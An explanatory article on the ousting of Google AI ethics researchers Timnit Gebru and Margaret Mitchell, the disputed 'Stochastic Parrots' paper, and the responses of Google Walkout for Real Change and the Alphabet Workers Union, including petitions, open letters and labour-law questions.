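# How the Alphabet Workers Union and other Google workers responded to the ousting of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

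## The disputed paper, the two departures and the rival accounts of them

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about twelve researchers who studied the social harms of artificial intelligence. Gebru left the company on 2 December 2020, after a vice president ordered her to withdraw a research paper or take her name off it. Google says she resigned, but she says Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Employees protested against both departures, mostly through two groups. Google Walkout for Real Change, which had organised the company's 2018 walkouts, ran a petition for Gebru. The Alphabet Workers Union, which announced itself in January 2021 and is made up of employees and contractors of Google's parent company, defended Mitchell as a member. The company and the researchers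 give different accounts of much of what the employees objected to.

### The team and its paper

Mitchell, a specialist in software that generates language from images, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017. Alex Hanna, one of its researchers, said in Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous". Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial software for identifying gender from faces worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers in the field.

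The team mainly did research, but it also advised product groups. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, gives the example of Gmail's Smart Reply, which defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member spoke privately with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature.

Both women complained repeatedly about how Google Research treated women and people of colour. In late 2018 they told Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI work, that women were getting lower titles than less qualified men and that a colleague faced accusations of sexual harassment at another institution. About a month later Dean put the accused man in charge of a significant new project. Dean fired him in July 2019, for "leadership issues" according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Google says it had begun investigating as soon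 as it received the reports. Some colleagues found Gebru difficult, and one told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Gebru still thought things were improving. Twelve days after her exit, she told MIT Technology Review that the team had grown and had won money to hire social scientists, and that she had begun to think Dean supported it.

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google built one called BERT in 2018 and later used it in its search engine. In 2020 the laboratory OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which learned from almost half a trillion words, compared with 3.3 billion for BERT. That September, forty Google employees met to discuss the technology's future, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. The same month, Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington,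 and the two agreed to write about the technology's risks. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more Google colleagues.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) draw on earlier studies rather than new experiments to argue that researchers should weigh the drawbacks before building ever larger models. They begin with energy use, citing an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training a model together with an automated search for its best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Training a basic version of BERT once, without tuning, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They argue that the people who suffer first from climate change gain least from the technology, and ask whether residents of the Maldives should bear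 the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi.

Their argument about training data starts with who writes on the internet. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also reduced the amount of writing by and for LGBTQ people. A model picks up the prejudices in such text, and nobody can examine them properly once a dataset is too large to document. Bender and colleagues want researchers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers.

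They also think that the field was misdirecting its effort. The language models of 2020 were beating tests meant to measure understanding, but when researchers carefully altered the test data, they found that the models had relied on accidental cues. Higher scores therefore might not be progress towards a machine that understands language. The worry behind the title is that people assume fluent text has a meaning and an author behind it. The authors call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, with no reference to meaning. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", and warn that longer and more fluent output could hide such errors better.

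### From approval to dismissal

On 7 October 2020, Gebru submitted the paper for publication approval, the internal check Google requires before research leaves the company. She got approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*, though VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) dates the approval to September. The paper then went to a conference on fairness and technology planned for the following March. In an October performance review, Dean had encouraged Gebru to work on making language software consistent with Google's AI principles, and when she told him about the draft, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

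On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting that afternoon with about two and a half hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper, or remove the names of its Google authors, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes from the time, it contained no specific edits. Its unnamed writers complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper. Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November by asking her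 to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to settle her team. She sent the other to "Brain Women and Allies", an internal list for women in Google Brain, the laboratory that housed the Ethical AI team. In it she described the order to retract the paper, accused the company of silencing marginalised people, and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces this second email in full.

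The following night one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Google had cut off her work account. She found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox that ended her employment immediately. Dean gave research staff his version of events on 3 December. On 7 December Google employees answered him point by point in a letter that Google Walkout for Real Change published.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her email and other systems. On 20 January it said she had set off an internal security system and it had suspended her. It fired her on 19 February, the day after announcing that an executive, Marian Croak, would take charge of most of its work on responsible AI.

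The paper appeared that March with four names on it instead of seven. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, an employer had required some of the authors to remove their names. Bender (2022) lists the other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, as authors in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides.

### The two-week rule and the missing research

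In the email that Platformer published, Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper before it left the company, and that the authors had shared this one only a day before their deadline. He said they then obtained approval and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. According to Dean, a team from several departments later examined the paper and judged it below Google's standard. He added that the company had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, which counts against any suggestion that it routinely silenced them.

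The employees who wrote the 7 December letter answered with figures from Google's own approval data. Most approvals came right before the deadline, and 41% came after it, Vice reported. Several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the rule evenly. None of this shows that there was no rule. The figures come from one side of the dispute, and they cover papers in general rather than papers that criticised a technology Google was selling. But if they are even roughly right, lateness cannot by itself explain an order to retract.

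The paper's subject should not have surprised anyone either. Gebru said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper at least two months before the submission deadline (Fortune, 2020). According to the letter, a subject expert and Bengio had approved the paper, and nearly thirty colleagues had assessed it. Dean could reply that circulating a draft among colleagues is no substitute for formal review, and his complaint about a day's notice may be accurate but incomplete.

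On quality, he wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", both on the efficiency of newer models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it had 128 citations and that she had sent drafts to many of the people it cited, including developers of large language models and people likely to disagree. She still had a document full of their comments to work through. Her account gives both sides some support, since it means the draft needed more work and its authors were about to do it. The letter writers said that the final version was not due for more than a month, and that managers had given the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise. Dean maintained that the authors had received feedback. Both statements about feedback can be true, since Bengio delivered it aloud. Google later told Simonite that managers had withheld written feedback partly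 because they feared Gebru would circulate it within the company.

Outside readers were mostly puzzled by the controversy over the paper. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft, called it "very solid and well-researched" (Bio-IT World, *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*, 2020). Another academic found it "middle of the road", and the conference's reviewers accepted it.

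Dean's most persistent criticism was that the energy section described the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". He repeated it so often that colleagues joked about putting his objection to section three on his tombstone. The objection has some merit. The figure of 284 tonnes covers a search for a design as well as the training of a model, so a reader who takes it as the figure for training any language model will greatly overestimate the impact. If newer methods and hardware need much less energy, a 2019 estimate would also soon be out of date. However, Dean's email did not name the studies he had in mind, so the staff who read it could not judge how much difference they made.

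The published text answers part of the criticism. Bender and her colleagues mention the design search when they give the figure, and they describe smaller models that sometimes match the original BERT, but they do not think such savings solve the problem. They note that the computing power used to train the largest systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and that running a model can cost far more in the long run than training it. Dean was therefore talking about energy per unit of work, while they were concerned with the total and who bears it. His complaint about bias has some support even in the final version, which gives more space to why automated tests miss prejudice than to techniques for reducing it. It is harder to say what Google's reviewers saw in November, because Bender and her colleagues were still checking sources for the published version in January 2021, after the quarrel.

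Gebru's supporters suspect that the real objection to the paper was commercial, which is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial. Search, which used BERT, had brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others at Google blamed a turf war with responsible-AI groups that worked more closely with product teams. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why, and Gebru herself doubted that the paper alone had ended her job.

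### Resigned or fired

The email in which Gebru set out her conditions would do much to settle how she left, but it had not become public when Data Center Dynamics covered the dispute, and outsiders have had to rely on paraphrases. These broadly agree that she listed conditions and said she would leave at some later date if Google refused them. Dean told staff that her conditions included being told the name of every person he and Kacholia had consulted, along with their exact comments. Google's position is that she had offered to resign by writing this, and that the company could accept her resignation if it could not meet her terms.

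Gebru answers that she proposed to discuss a departure and never submitted a resignation. She says she was "resignated". Vice reported that Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. According to VentureBeat, Gebru and Mitchell have gone further and said that Gebru never offered to resign at all, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave if Google turned her down.

Kacholia's reply is the best evidence on the point. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes Kacholia as writing that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", so she accepted that Gebru had a later date in mind. Her reason for the hurry was that parts of Gebru's message to the women's list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", not the conditions Gebru had set. Gebru raised the idea of leaving, but Google chose to make it immediate because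 of her conduct.

Dean said to staff that Gebru had told hundreds of people in that message to stop work on diversity programmes. In the text, which is public, Gebru did tell her readers to stop writing documents, and she was scathing about the company's diversity targets. Dean left out that she also advised them to put their effort into holding leaders accountable and finding pressure from outside.

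Vice reported that in California, a worker who announces a resignation by a certain date, and whose employer then ends the job immediately, counts as fired. Vice cited no statute or case. The rule it described also depends on a date, and by the available accounts Gebru had left hers open and made her departure conditional on Google's answer. Google could argue that its refusal met her condition, while Gebru could argue that she had never completed a resignation for it to accept. Press accounts of the email are not enough to settle whether she legally resigned or was fired.

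### The files Mitchell moved

Google said its investigation found that Mitchell had committed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. The most serious was that she had taken confidential, business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. If that is accurate, the company had a strong case for dismissing her. An employer has to protect its staff's personal information whatever the motive of the person copying it, and many employers would dismiss someone for a less serious breach.

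The other account comes largely from unnamed sources. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell had written a script to pull notes from her corporate Gmail account about incidents she regarded as discriminatory. She was confident that the same sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's removal. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other addresses. Her lawyers said in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". That claim concerns Google's motive and does not settle the question of the files.

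Mitchell had some reason to want her own copies. When the man whom Dean had fired in 2019 threatened legal action, Google's lawyers had suggested that Gebru and a colleague who had reported him hire their own counsel. That didn't give Mitchell permission to export the files, but her account and Google's conflict less than they appear to. Emails about discrimination would name colleagues and describe what they had done, so Google could accurately call them private data and Mitchell could accurately call them a record of mistreatment. The claim about business-sensitive documents, however, rests on Google's word, because there is no public inventory of the files to check it against.

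## The Google Walkout petitions and the appeal to outside institutions

By the evening of 3 December 2020, a day after Gebru lost her job, Google Walkout for Real Change had posted a petition supporting her on its Medium page. The group took its name from the protest of 1 November 2018, when employees around the world walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers counted 20,000 participants in 50 cities, according to VentureBeat. A week before the walkout, the New York Times had reported that Google gave a $90 million severance package to Andy Rubin, an executive it had asked to resign over sexual misconduct allegations.

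The protesters wanted Google to stop forcing staff to take legal claims to private arbitration instead of court, to end unequal pay, to publish a report on sexual harassment and to put an employee representative on its board. Google gave way on arbitration, but Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that most of the other demands remained unmet two years later. Two Google workers pointed out in San Jose Inside's *We Are Responsible for the Technology We Bring into the World* that the arbitration change covered only full-time employees, not contractors. By July 2019 four of the seven main organisers had left the company. Two of them, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said Google had retaliated against them.

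By late 2020, outsiders could see little more of the group than its Medium page and a Twitter account with about 9,500 followers. It was not a union and could not bargain with Google for anyone. Sources differ on who ran it. Bruce Hahne (2020), in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, thought former employees "almost certainly" maintained the Twitter account and had organised the petition. Silicon UK's *Support Grows For 'Fired' Google AI Expert* describes the people behind the account as current and former employees. The instructions for signing make the second description more likely. Outsiders were asked to email the organisers, preferably from an institutional address, but Google staff signed through a link on the company's internal network, which someone who still worked there presumably set up. Anonymity protected whoever wrote the posts, but it also meant the group's authority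 depended mostly on how many people signed.

### Three demands to Google

The petitioners called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. They wanted Dean, Kacholia and anyone else involved in the decision to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how the company's leaders had decided to reject the paper. They also wanted Google to explain the decision to the public, including its users and academic researchers, because the affair had become "a matter of public concern". Finally, they called on Google Research to make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", with clear guidelines on how it would review research.

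None of the demands required Google to take Gebru back. The meeting and public explanation concerned one past decision, which Dean had already explained in his email to research staff, but the petitioners did not believe his explanation. Only the commitment on research would have constrained Google in later disputes over papers, and the petitioners left Google to write the rules and judge its own compliance. They set no deadline and no penalty if Google ignored the demands.

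The petition collected more than four-fifths of its Google signatures in about the first week and hardly grew after the middle of December. NPR (2020) counted more than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders on the evening of 3 December, and Dice (2020) put the figures at 591 and 823 the next day. They had reached 2,278 and 3,114 by 10 December, according to People of Color in Tech (2020), and had passed 2,600 and 4,300 by 15 December, according to MIT Technology Review. The last published count was 2,695 Google workers and 4,302 supporters from universities, industry and civil society.

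The number of Google employees who signed was about a seventh of the turnout organisers had claimed for the 2018 walkout. The comparison isn't quite fair, since harassment policy affected everyone at the company, while this petition concerned one researcher and one paper. Gebru had expected some support but told MIT Technology Review that she "definitely did not expect" so much. She was also worried about the risks her supporters were taking.

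### The Ethical AI team's letter

Gebru's former team wrote its own list of demands, which team member Alex Hanna sent to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and other managers on 16 December. By then, Pichai had told staff that he was investigating Gebru's departure.

The team's requests were much more specific than the petition's. The team wanted Kacholia removed from its reporting chain because its members had "lost trust in her as a leader". They wanted her and Dean to apologise to Gebru, and they wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior post. They also called for racial literacy training for management and a public commitment to academic integrity. Their research, they wrote, "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". They wanted to be equally free to investigate AI used by Google's competitors.

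VentureBeat obtained a copy and reported further demands. The team gave Google until the end of March 2021 to clarify how it reviewed research on sensitive subjects. It wanted a public guarantee of research integrity, including in areas tied to Google's business, such as large language models and JFT-300, a collection of more than a billion labelled images. The team also asked to keep Samy Bengio as its direct manager, and warned that companies sometimes use reorganisations to assign new managers to employees who have organised.

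These demands came from a fear that the pressure on Gebru's paper would spread to other work. Emily Bender, her co-author, told NPR's Bobby Allyn that she expected a "chilling effect" on researchers still at Google, who would wonder when someone might suddenly retract their work too.

In February 2021 Google placed the team under Marian Croak, who reported directly to Dean, the head of AI. This appeared to meet one of the letter's requests by removing Kacholia from the reporting line between the team and Dean, but Google did it through the kind of reorganisation the team had warned against. A source told VentureBeat that discussions about bringing the company's fairness work under one leader had begun before Gebru left, so the letter may have had little to do with the change.

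### The letter of 8 March 2021

The organisers of Google Walkout had addressed their December petition to Google. After the company dismissed Mitchell, they published an open letter on 8 March, "The Future Must Be Ethical", asking other institutions to put pressure on it. They wrote that Google was "not committed to making itself better" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed, 2021) and that organised workers would have to hold it accountable, with the help of social movements, civil society and researchers elsewhere.

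In December, Gebru had told MIT Technology Review that universities and conferences should rethink how much money they took from large companies, and that some people wanted conferences to adopt a "no censorship" code of conduct. The March letter turned these ideas into requests.

The organisers asked academic conferences to require a copy of a company's publication approval policy with every paper its researchers submitted, and to refuse to review any paper that lawyers or "similar corporate representatives" had edited. Much of the important work in computer science appears at conferences, so the second rule would have given companies a reason to keep lawyers from editing their researchers' papers. VentureBeat cites a Reuters report in which a co-author of another Google paper on language models called the legal department's edits "deeply insidious".

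The proposal would have been hard to apply. Conference organisers could not have learned from a company's written policy what a lawyer had done to a particular paper, so they would have had to rely on authors to report their own employer. A rejection would also have hurt the author first, who might have fought the edits and lost. As Inside Higher Ed reports the wording, the rule did not distinguish between a lawyer who softened a finding and one who removed a trade secret.

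The organisers asked universities to stop taking Google's money until it committed to "clear and externally enforced and validated standards of research integrity". This addressed a weakness in the December petition, which had not provided for anyone outside Google to check whether it kept its word. The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers* reports that the letter singled out Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* had already raised the concern that Stanford wanted to embed ethics in AI while taking support from a company that had treated Gebru badly. Breaking such ties would have been difficult, since many academics held joint appointments with Google. The organisers also urged people Google was trying to recruit to turn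 it down.

Their last request went to state and national legislators. In a passage quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers* (2021), they described existing law on whistleblowing at technology companies as "wholly insufficient" and said researchers needed protection when they called out harmful technology. Two days before she lost her job, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on such a law for researchers in AI ethics. Sonia Katyal, a legal scholar at Berkeley, had told VentureBeat in December that existing protections were "totally insufficient". The week before the letter, a US national security commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had also recommended that the government protect workers who felt compelled to raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

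### Who refused Google, and what it cost

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared that March, was the first institution to refuse Google's support. According to The Dissenter, it suspended Google's sponsorship on 2 March, six days before the letter came out. The letter writers cited the decision as an example for others to follow, so the letter cannot have prompted it, although the wider outcry may have.

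FAccT's organisers limited the measure to one year's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run the conference's sponsorship, told Inside Higher Ed that it would "pause the sponsorship relationship" while it reconsidered its policy. Google's researchers could still attend and present their work. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education that the next year Google would be treated like any other organisation that wanted to be a sponsor. The conference would not discuss the money, including whether it had refunded Google.

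On 10 May three groups that support underrepresented people in AI research went further and ended their sponsorship relationship with Google, without saying how much money was involved. In a joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the company's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell and its dismissal of April Christina Curley, which they called a step backward in recruiting Black engineers. They invited Google's leaders to a meeting and urged the company to make changes "starting with the changes demanded by Google Walkout", which is the clearest sign that the employees' demands had reached outside institutions. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so its support is less surprising than the other two groups'.

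The refusals encouraged at least one further campaign. In a petition with 469 supporters, members of the AnitaB and GHC community asked the board of AnitaB.org to end its sponsorship relationship with Google, citing the three groups as an example.

Students targeted Google's recruitment with *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, a petition started by No Tech For Tyrants. They repeated the three demands made in December and pledged not to work for Google, or let it recruit them, until it truly met those demands. The petition's page shows a count of 719. Such a pledge affects a company only when it loses someone it wanted to hire, and there is no way to tell how many of those people Google would have tried to recruit.

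The known refusals came from a conference, community groups and students, and none came from the universities named in the letter. Nobody has published a figure for what Google lost. The financial effect on a company of Google's size can hardly have mattered, and losing the funding probably hurt the community groups more than losing their goodwill hurt Google. If the refusals hurt Google, they did so by damaging its reputation among the researchers it hoped to hire, which is much harder to measure.

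### Bruce Hahne's critique

Hahne, a former Google employee, had argued for this kind of strategy in his newsletter, "alphabetworkers", within days of Gebru's departure. He started the newsletter in February 2020, almost a year before the Alphabet Workers Union announced itself, and it is easy to mistake for a union publication. In *Alphabet workers news*, he describes it as a list of news and commentary that he selects himself.

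Hahne thought the campaign for Gebru had succeeded as publicity. Gebru had said publicly that Google fired her and had named Dean as the person responsible, which gave reporters a clear story. The release of her email to the women's list brought a second round of articles, and the petition brought a third. The petition also gave sympathetic outsiders something simple to do. Hahne called the coverage "a set of small victories" that would make Google think twice before pushing out another employee of colour, or at least make it "more devious".

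But he objected that all three demands were addressed to Google and amounted to "Google, do better". The 2018 organisers had made the same kind of appeal, and he thought such appeals were "doomed to failure" on their own because the company would change only if outsiders made refusing harder. He suggested that pension funds look into suing management on behalf of shareholders, as investors had just done at Pinterest. He also wanted historically Black colleges to warn their students about Google, and the members of Congress who represented the area around its headquarters to speak out.

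The March letter followed much of Hahne's reasoning, though there is no evidence that its writers had read him. They too gave up on persuading Google and turned to recruits, universities and legislators, but they left out shareholders, perhaps the only group on Hahne's list with direct financial leverage over management.

"Doomed to failure" is still too strong. Workers who addressed only Google had won an end to forced arbitration in 2018. That year they also protested against Google's part in a Pentagon programme to use AI with drones, and the company did not renew the contract. These examples suggest that the form of pressure matters as much as its target. A walkout interrupts work, and engineers who object to a project may refuse to build it, but signing a petition puts no pressure on the employer unless the signers might later do more.

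Hahne also complained that no labour group inside Google, and no group for women or people of colour there, had publicly stood by Gebru. He concluded that the "labor-only" theory, in which organised workers are the only source of power, was "simply wrong", and recommended alliances between unions and community groups. He was writing only days into the dispute, before the union had gone public. Google's Black Researchers group and a diversity working group did write letters supporting Gebru, which the Ethical AI team endorsed in its own letter to management. His conclusion also goes further than his evidence. The campaign had mostly won publicity when he wrote, and winning that without a union doesn't show what a union would have added.

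He also gave employees too little credit. Outsiders could sign petitions and write articles, but they had no access to Google's approval records. Employees used those records in their 7 December reply to Dean to challenge his claim that Gebru had broken an ordinary rule. This probably helped Gebru more than another thousand signatures would have, because Google was telling people that her paper fell below its standard.

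Gebru's view of worker organising lies somewhere between Hahne's and the one he was attacking. She shared his belief that Google would not reform itself, but she thought workers would be the first to notice when something was wrong. Brown's *Ex-Google researcher* describes a conference in late 2021 where she welcomed the fact that "workers are building power" and gave the protest over the drone contract as an example. She thought researchers needed much stronger labour law before they could safely organise against problems they saw, but that a coalition could do a lot even without it. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) reports that she also told European lawmakers that technology workers needed more legal protection because they are often the first line of defence against harmful AI, as she had been.

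Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, two members of Gebru's former team, had lost patience with petitions by February 2022, when they resigned to join the research institute she had founded. In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022), Hanna writes that management stayed silent when employees produced evidence against Dean's account of the approval process. Baker, an engineer, lists responding to petitions among the "perks" that Google no longer thought worth offering. Baker still saw value in collective action, however, and described organising with other engineers and the Alphabet Workers Union as "deeply grounding, heartening experiences".

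## What the Alphabet Workers Union said and what it could do

The founders of the union Baker organised with were still building it in secret when Gebru lost her job, so it could not speak publicly. The Alphabet Workers Union's own history traces its origins to the months after the 2018 walkout, when organisers set up committees at individual offices and met weekly over lunch. In late 2019 Google fired several employees known for workplace activism. The organisers decided that they were starting from scratch with every dispute and lacked the power to stand up to management. They contacted the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a national union with about 700,000 members, and met its representatives in January 2020 to plan a union at Alphabet.

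The union's organizers had planned to launch later in 2021 but moved the date up after Gebru's exit, according to Michigan Public's *Google Workers Speak Out About Why They Formed A Union* (2021). They went public on 4 January. At a workshop the month before, someone asked Gebru whether a union would protect AI ethics researchers. She replied that "some sort of union has to happen", VentureBeat reported.

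Parul Koul and Chewy Shaw, engineers and the union's elected chair and vice chair, cited Gebru's case in a New York Times article as the most recent of several grievances, which included AI work for the Defense Department and Google's failure to retain people of colour. They wrote that thousands of colleagues had demanded an explanation for her departure, and that some had decided they could no longer work at Alphabet in good conscience. They argued that executives answered every protest with token promises, so workers needed a lasting structure with elected leaders and dues-paying members.

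Gebru's case supported this argument, since Google had responded to the outcry by promising an investigation but had not changed its rules. Some of the other examples supported it less. Koul and Shaw credited organised workers with making Google drop a Pentagon project and a censored search engine for China, but those workers had done so without a union.

Opening the union to contractors mattered because, by the founders' estimate, about half the people working at Google were not direct employees and had lower pay and less job security. When the article appeared, 226 people had signed union cards. Membership passed 600 within the first week.

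### The statement of 20 January 2021

The union was sixteen days old when it defended Mitchell. In *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), it announced that she and many others on the Ethical AI team were members. It gave no number, but the team was so small that even a handful of members would have made it one of the more heavily unionised parts of Google.

The union's main accusation was that Mitchell's suspension and Gebru's "firing" were together "an attack on the people" trying to make Google's technology more ethical. Google had cut off both leaders of one team within seven weeks, which was reason enough to suspect a connection. But the union offered no evidence that the same people made both decisions or made them for the same reason. It also followed Gebru in calling her departure a firing, without mentioning Google's account.

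The union was more careful about Mitchell. It wrote that the targeting of the team's leaders called Google's commitment to ethics into question "regardless of the outcome of the company's investigation". It therefore did not have to vouch for what she had done with the files, which its officers may not have known. Fox Business' headline, *New Google union condemns investigation of AI ethics researcher*, overstated the union's position. The union had objected to the suspension and to Google's public comments, not to the investigation itself.

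The union's best argument concerned Google's comments about Mitchell. Google usually refuses to discuss personnel matters, but it had given Axios a statement about her. The union accused the company of trying to tarnish her reputation with claims that Google was still investigating. Google could have declined to comment, even if it argued that the story was already out. Gebru had announced the lockout on Twitter, as Fortune (2021) reported, which explains why reporters were asking.

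The union ended by promising to support members who faced harassment, retaliation or discrimination, and said it would be "vigilantly monitoring" the case. It did not ask Google to restore Mitchell's access, set a deadline, threaten to stop work or mention legal action. Mitchell's team had been much bolder in its December letter.

Google fired Mitchell thirty days later. There is no known union statement or legal filing about her dismissal. That day, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) cited the union's January statement and nothing newer. ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell* mentions the union only to note that Gebru's exit had helped lead to its formation. In April, *How Google's workers are pushing for a better Google* (Abril, 2021) listed the union's criticism of Mitchell's suspension among its activities, but no response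 to her firing.

The union may have helped her privately. Its finance chair, Christopher Schmidt, also spoke up for both women in an interview with LaborPress in early 2021. He said Google had to expect a team studying ethical AI to disagree with it sometimes, and that without academic freedom for such researchers the company was "going to make mistakes". But the list of demands issued in response to Mitchell's dismissal came from Google Walkout, in its letter of 8 March.

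### Minority status and the supervisor exclusion

In the United States, a union usually wins the right to bargain when most workers in a defined group vote for it in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that also hears charges of retaliation. The Alphabet Workers Union is a minority union, which means it acts for its members without majority support or official recognition, and Alphabet has no duty to bargain with it. Even so, the union promises in *Our mission* to use workers' power "to control what we work on and how it is used".

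The union had about 700 members in its second week, compared with some 130,000 Alphabet employees, according to Portside's *Google's New Union Is Already Addressing Political Issues*. That is about half of one per cent, but the comparison is rough because the employee figure includes people outside the United States and Canada, whom the union does not recruit, and excludes contractors, whom it admits.

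A union this small can still use labour law. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. If an employer punishes them for it, anyone may file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board within six months. The union could therefore file one for Gebru even though it launched after she was ousted.

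Google's accusation about files would not necessarily have defeated a charge on Mitchell's behalf either. On the day Gebru left, the NLRB issued a complaint accusing Google of spying on workers who were organising and illegally firing two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers. *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020) reports that Google had said the pair broke its data security rules. The following year, the agency's acting top lawyer concluded that Google may also have broken the law by firing three more activists, according to Gizmodo's *Biden's NLRB to Google*. Although these were allegations rather than rulings, they show that the agency was willing to question a security justification.

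The harder problem was that the Act excludes supervisors. The federal code, published by govinfo, defines a supervisor as someone with authority to hire, promote, assign, discipline or discharge other employees in the employer's interest, or to use similar listed powers. Any one of the twelve powers is enough if using it takes independent judgment and is not merely routine. A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of "Supervisor" Under the National Labor Relations Act* (2012). Supervisors may join a union, as Mitchell did, but the Act generally does not stop an employer from punishing them for it.

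Google called both women managers. Kacholia used the word in her final email to Gebru, and the company's statement on Mitchell's dismissal, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), refers to "this manager's conduct". Some evidence suggests that the word described their actual work. In a resignation letter published by the Tech Workers Coalition (2022), Alex Hanna names first Gebru and then Mitchell as manager. If they used their own judgment to hire researchers or assign their work, they probably met the definition. If executives above them made those decisions, they may not have, and Google would have had to prove that they met it.

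Gebru's message to the women's list looks a lot like the group activity the Act protects, so if she had been an ordinary employee, Google's own explanation might have helped her case. Mitchell would have faced the allegations about private data and business documents whatever her status.

No board or court is known to have ruled on whether either woman was a supervisor. Laws against race and sex discrimination do cover managers, which may be why Mitchell's lawyers emphasised her complaints about race and gender equity.

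### Why Shannon Wait got her job back

While Google was investigating Mitchell, the union took up the case of another suspended member. Shannon Wait repaired equipment at a Google data centre in South Carolina for a contractor called Modis. When she asked why some workers had not received a promised bonus, a supervisor told her in a message not to discuss wages with colleagues. She later complained on Facebook that managers would not replace her damaged water bottle, and publicly supported the union. Modis suspended her on 28 January, according to LaborPress.

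A week later, the union filed a charge accusing the companies of illegally banning talk about pay and retaliating against Wait (Alphabet Workers Union, *Workers Fight Google Contractor's Attempt to Bar Discussion of Wages*, 2021). The charge named Google as a joint employer, meaning a company that shares control over workers' conditions with the firm that formally employs them. Eidelson reported in *Union for Google's parent company files first complaint* (2021) that the filing was the union's first.

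The union said Wait was back at work within a week of the charge. Abril writes that Wait returned after about two weeks and received back pay and a new bottle. The two accounts are consistent if Abril was counting from the suspension.

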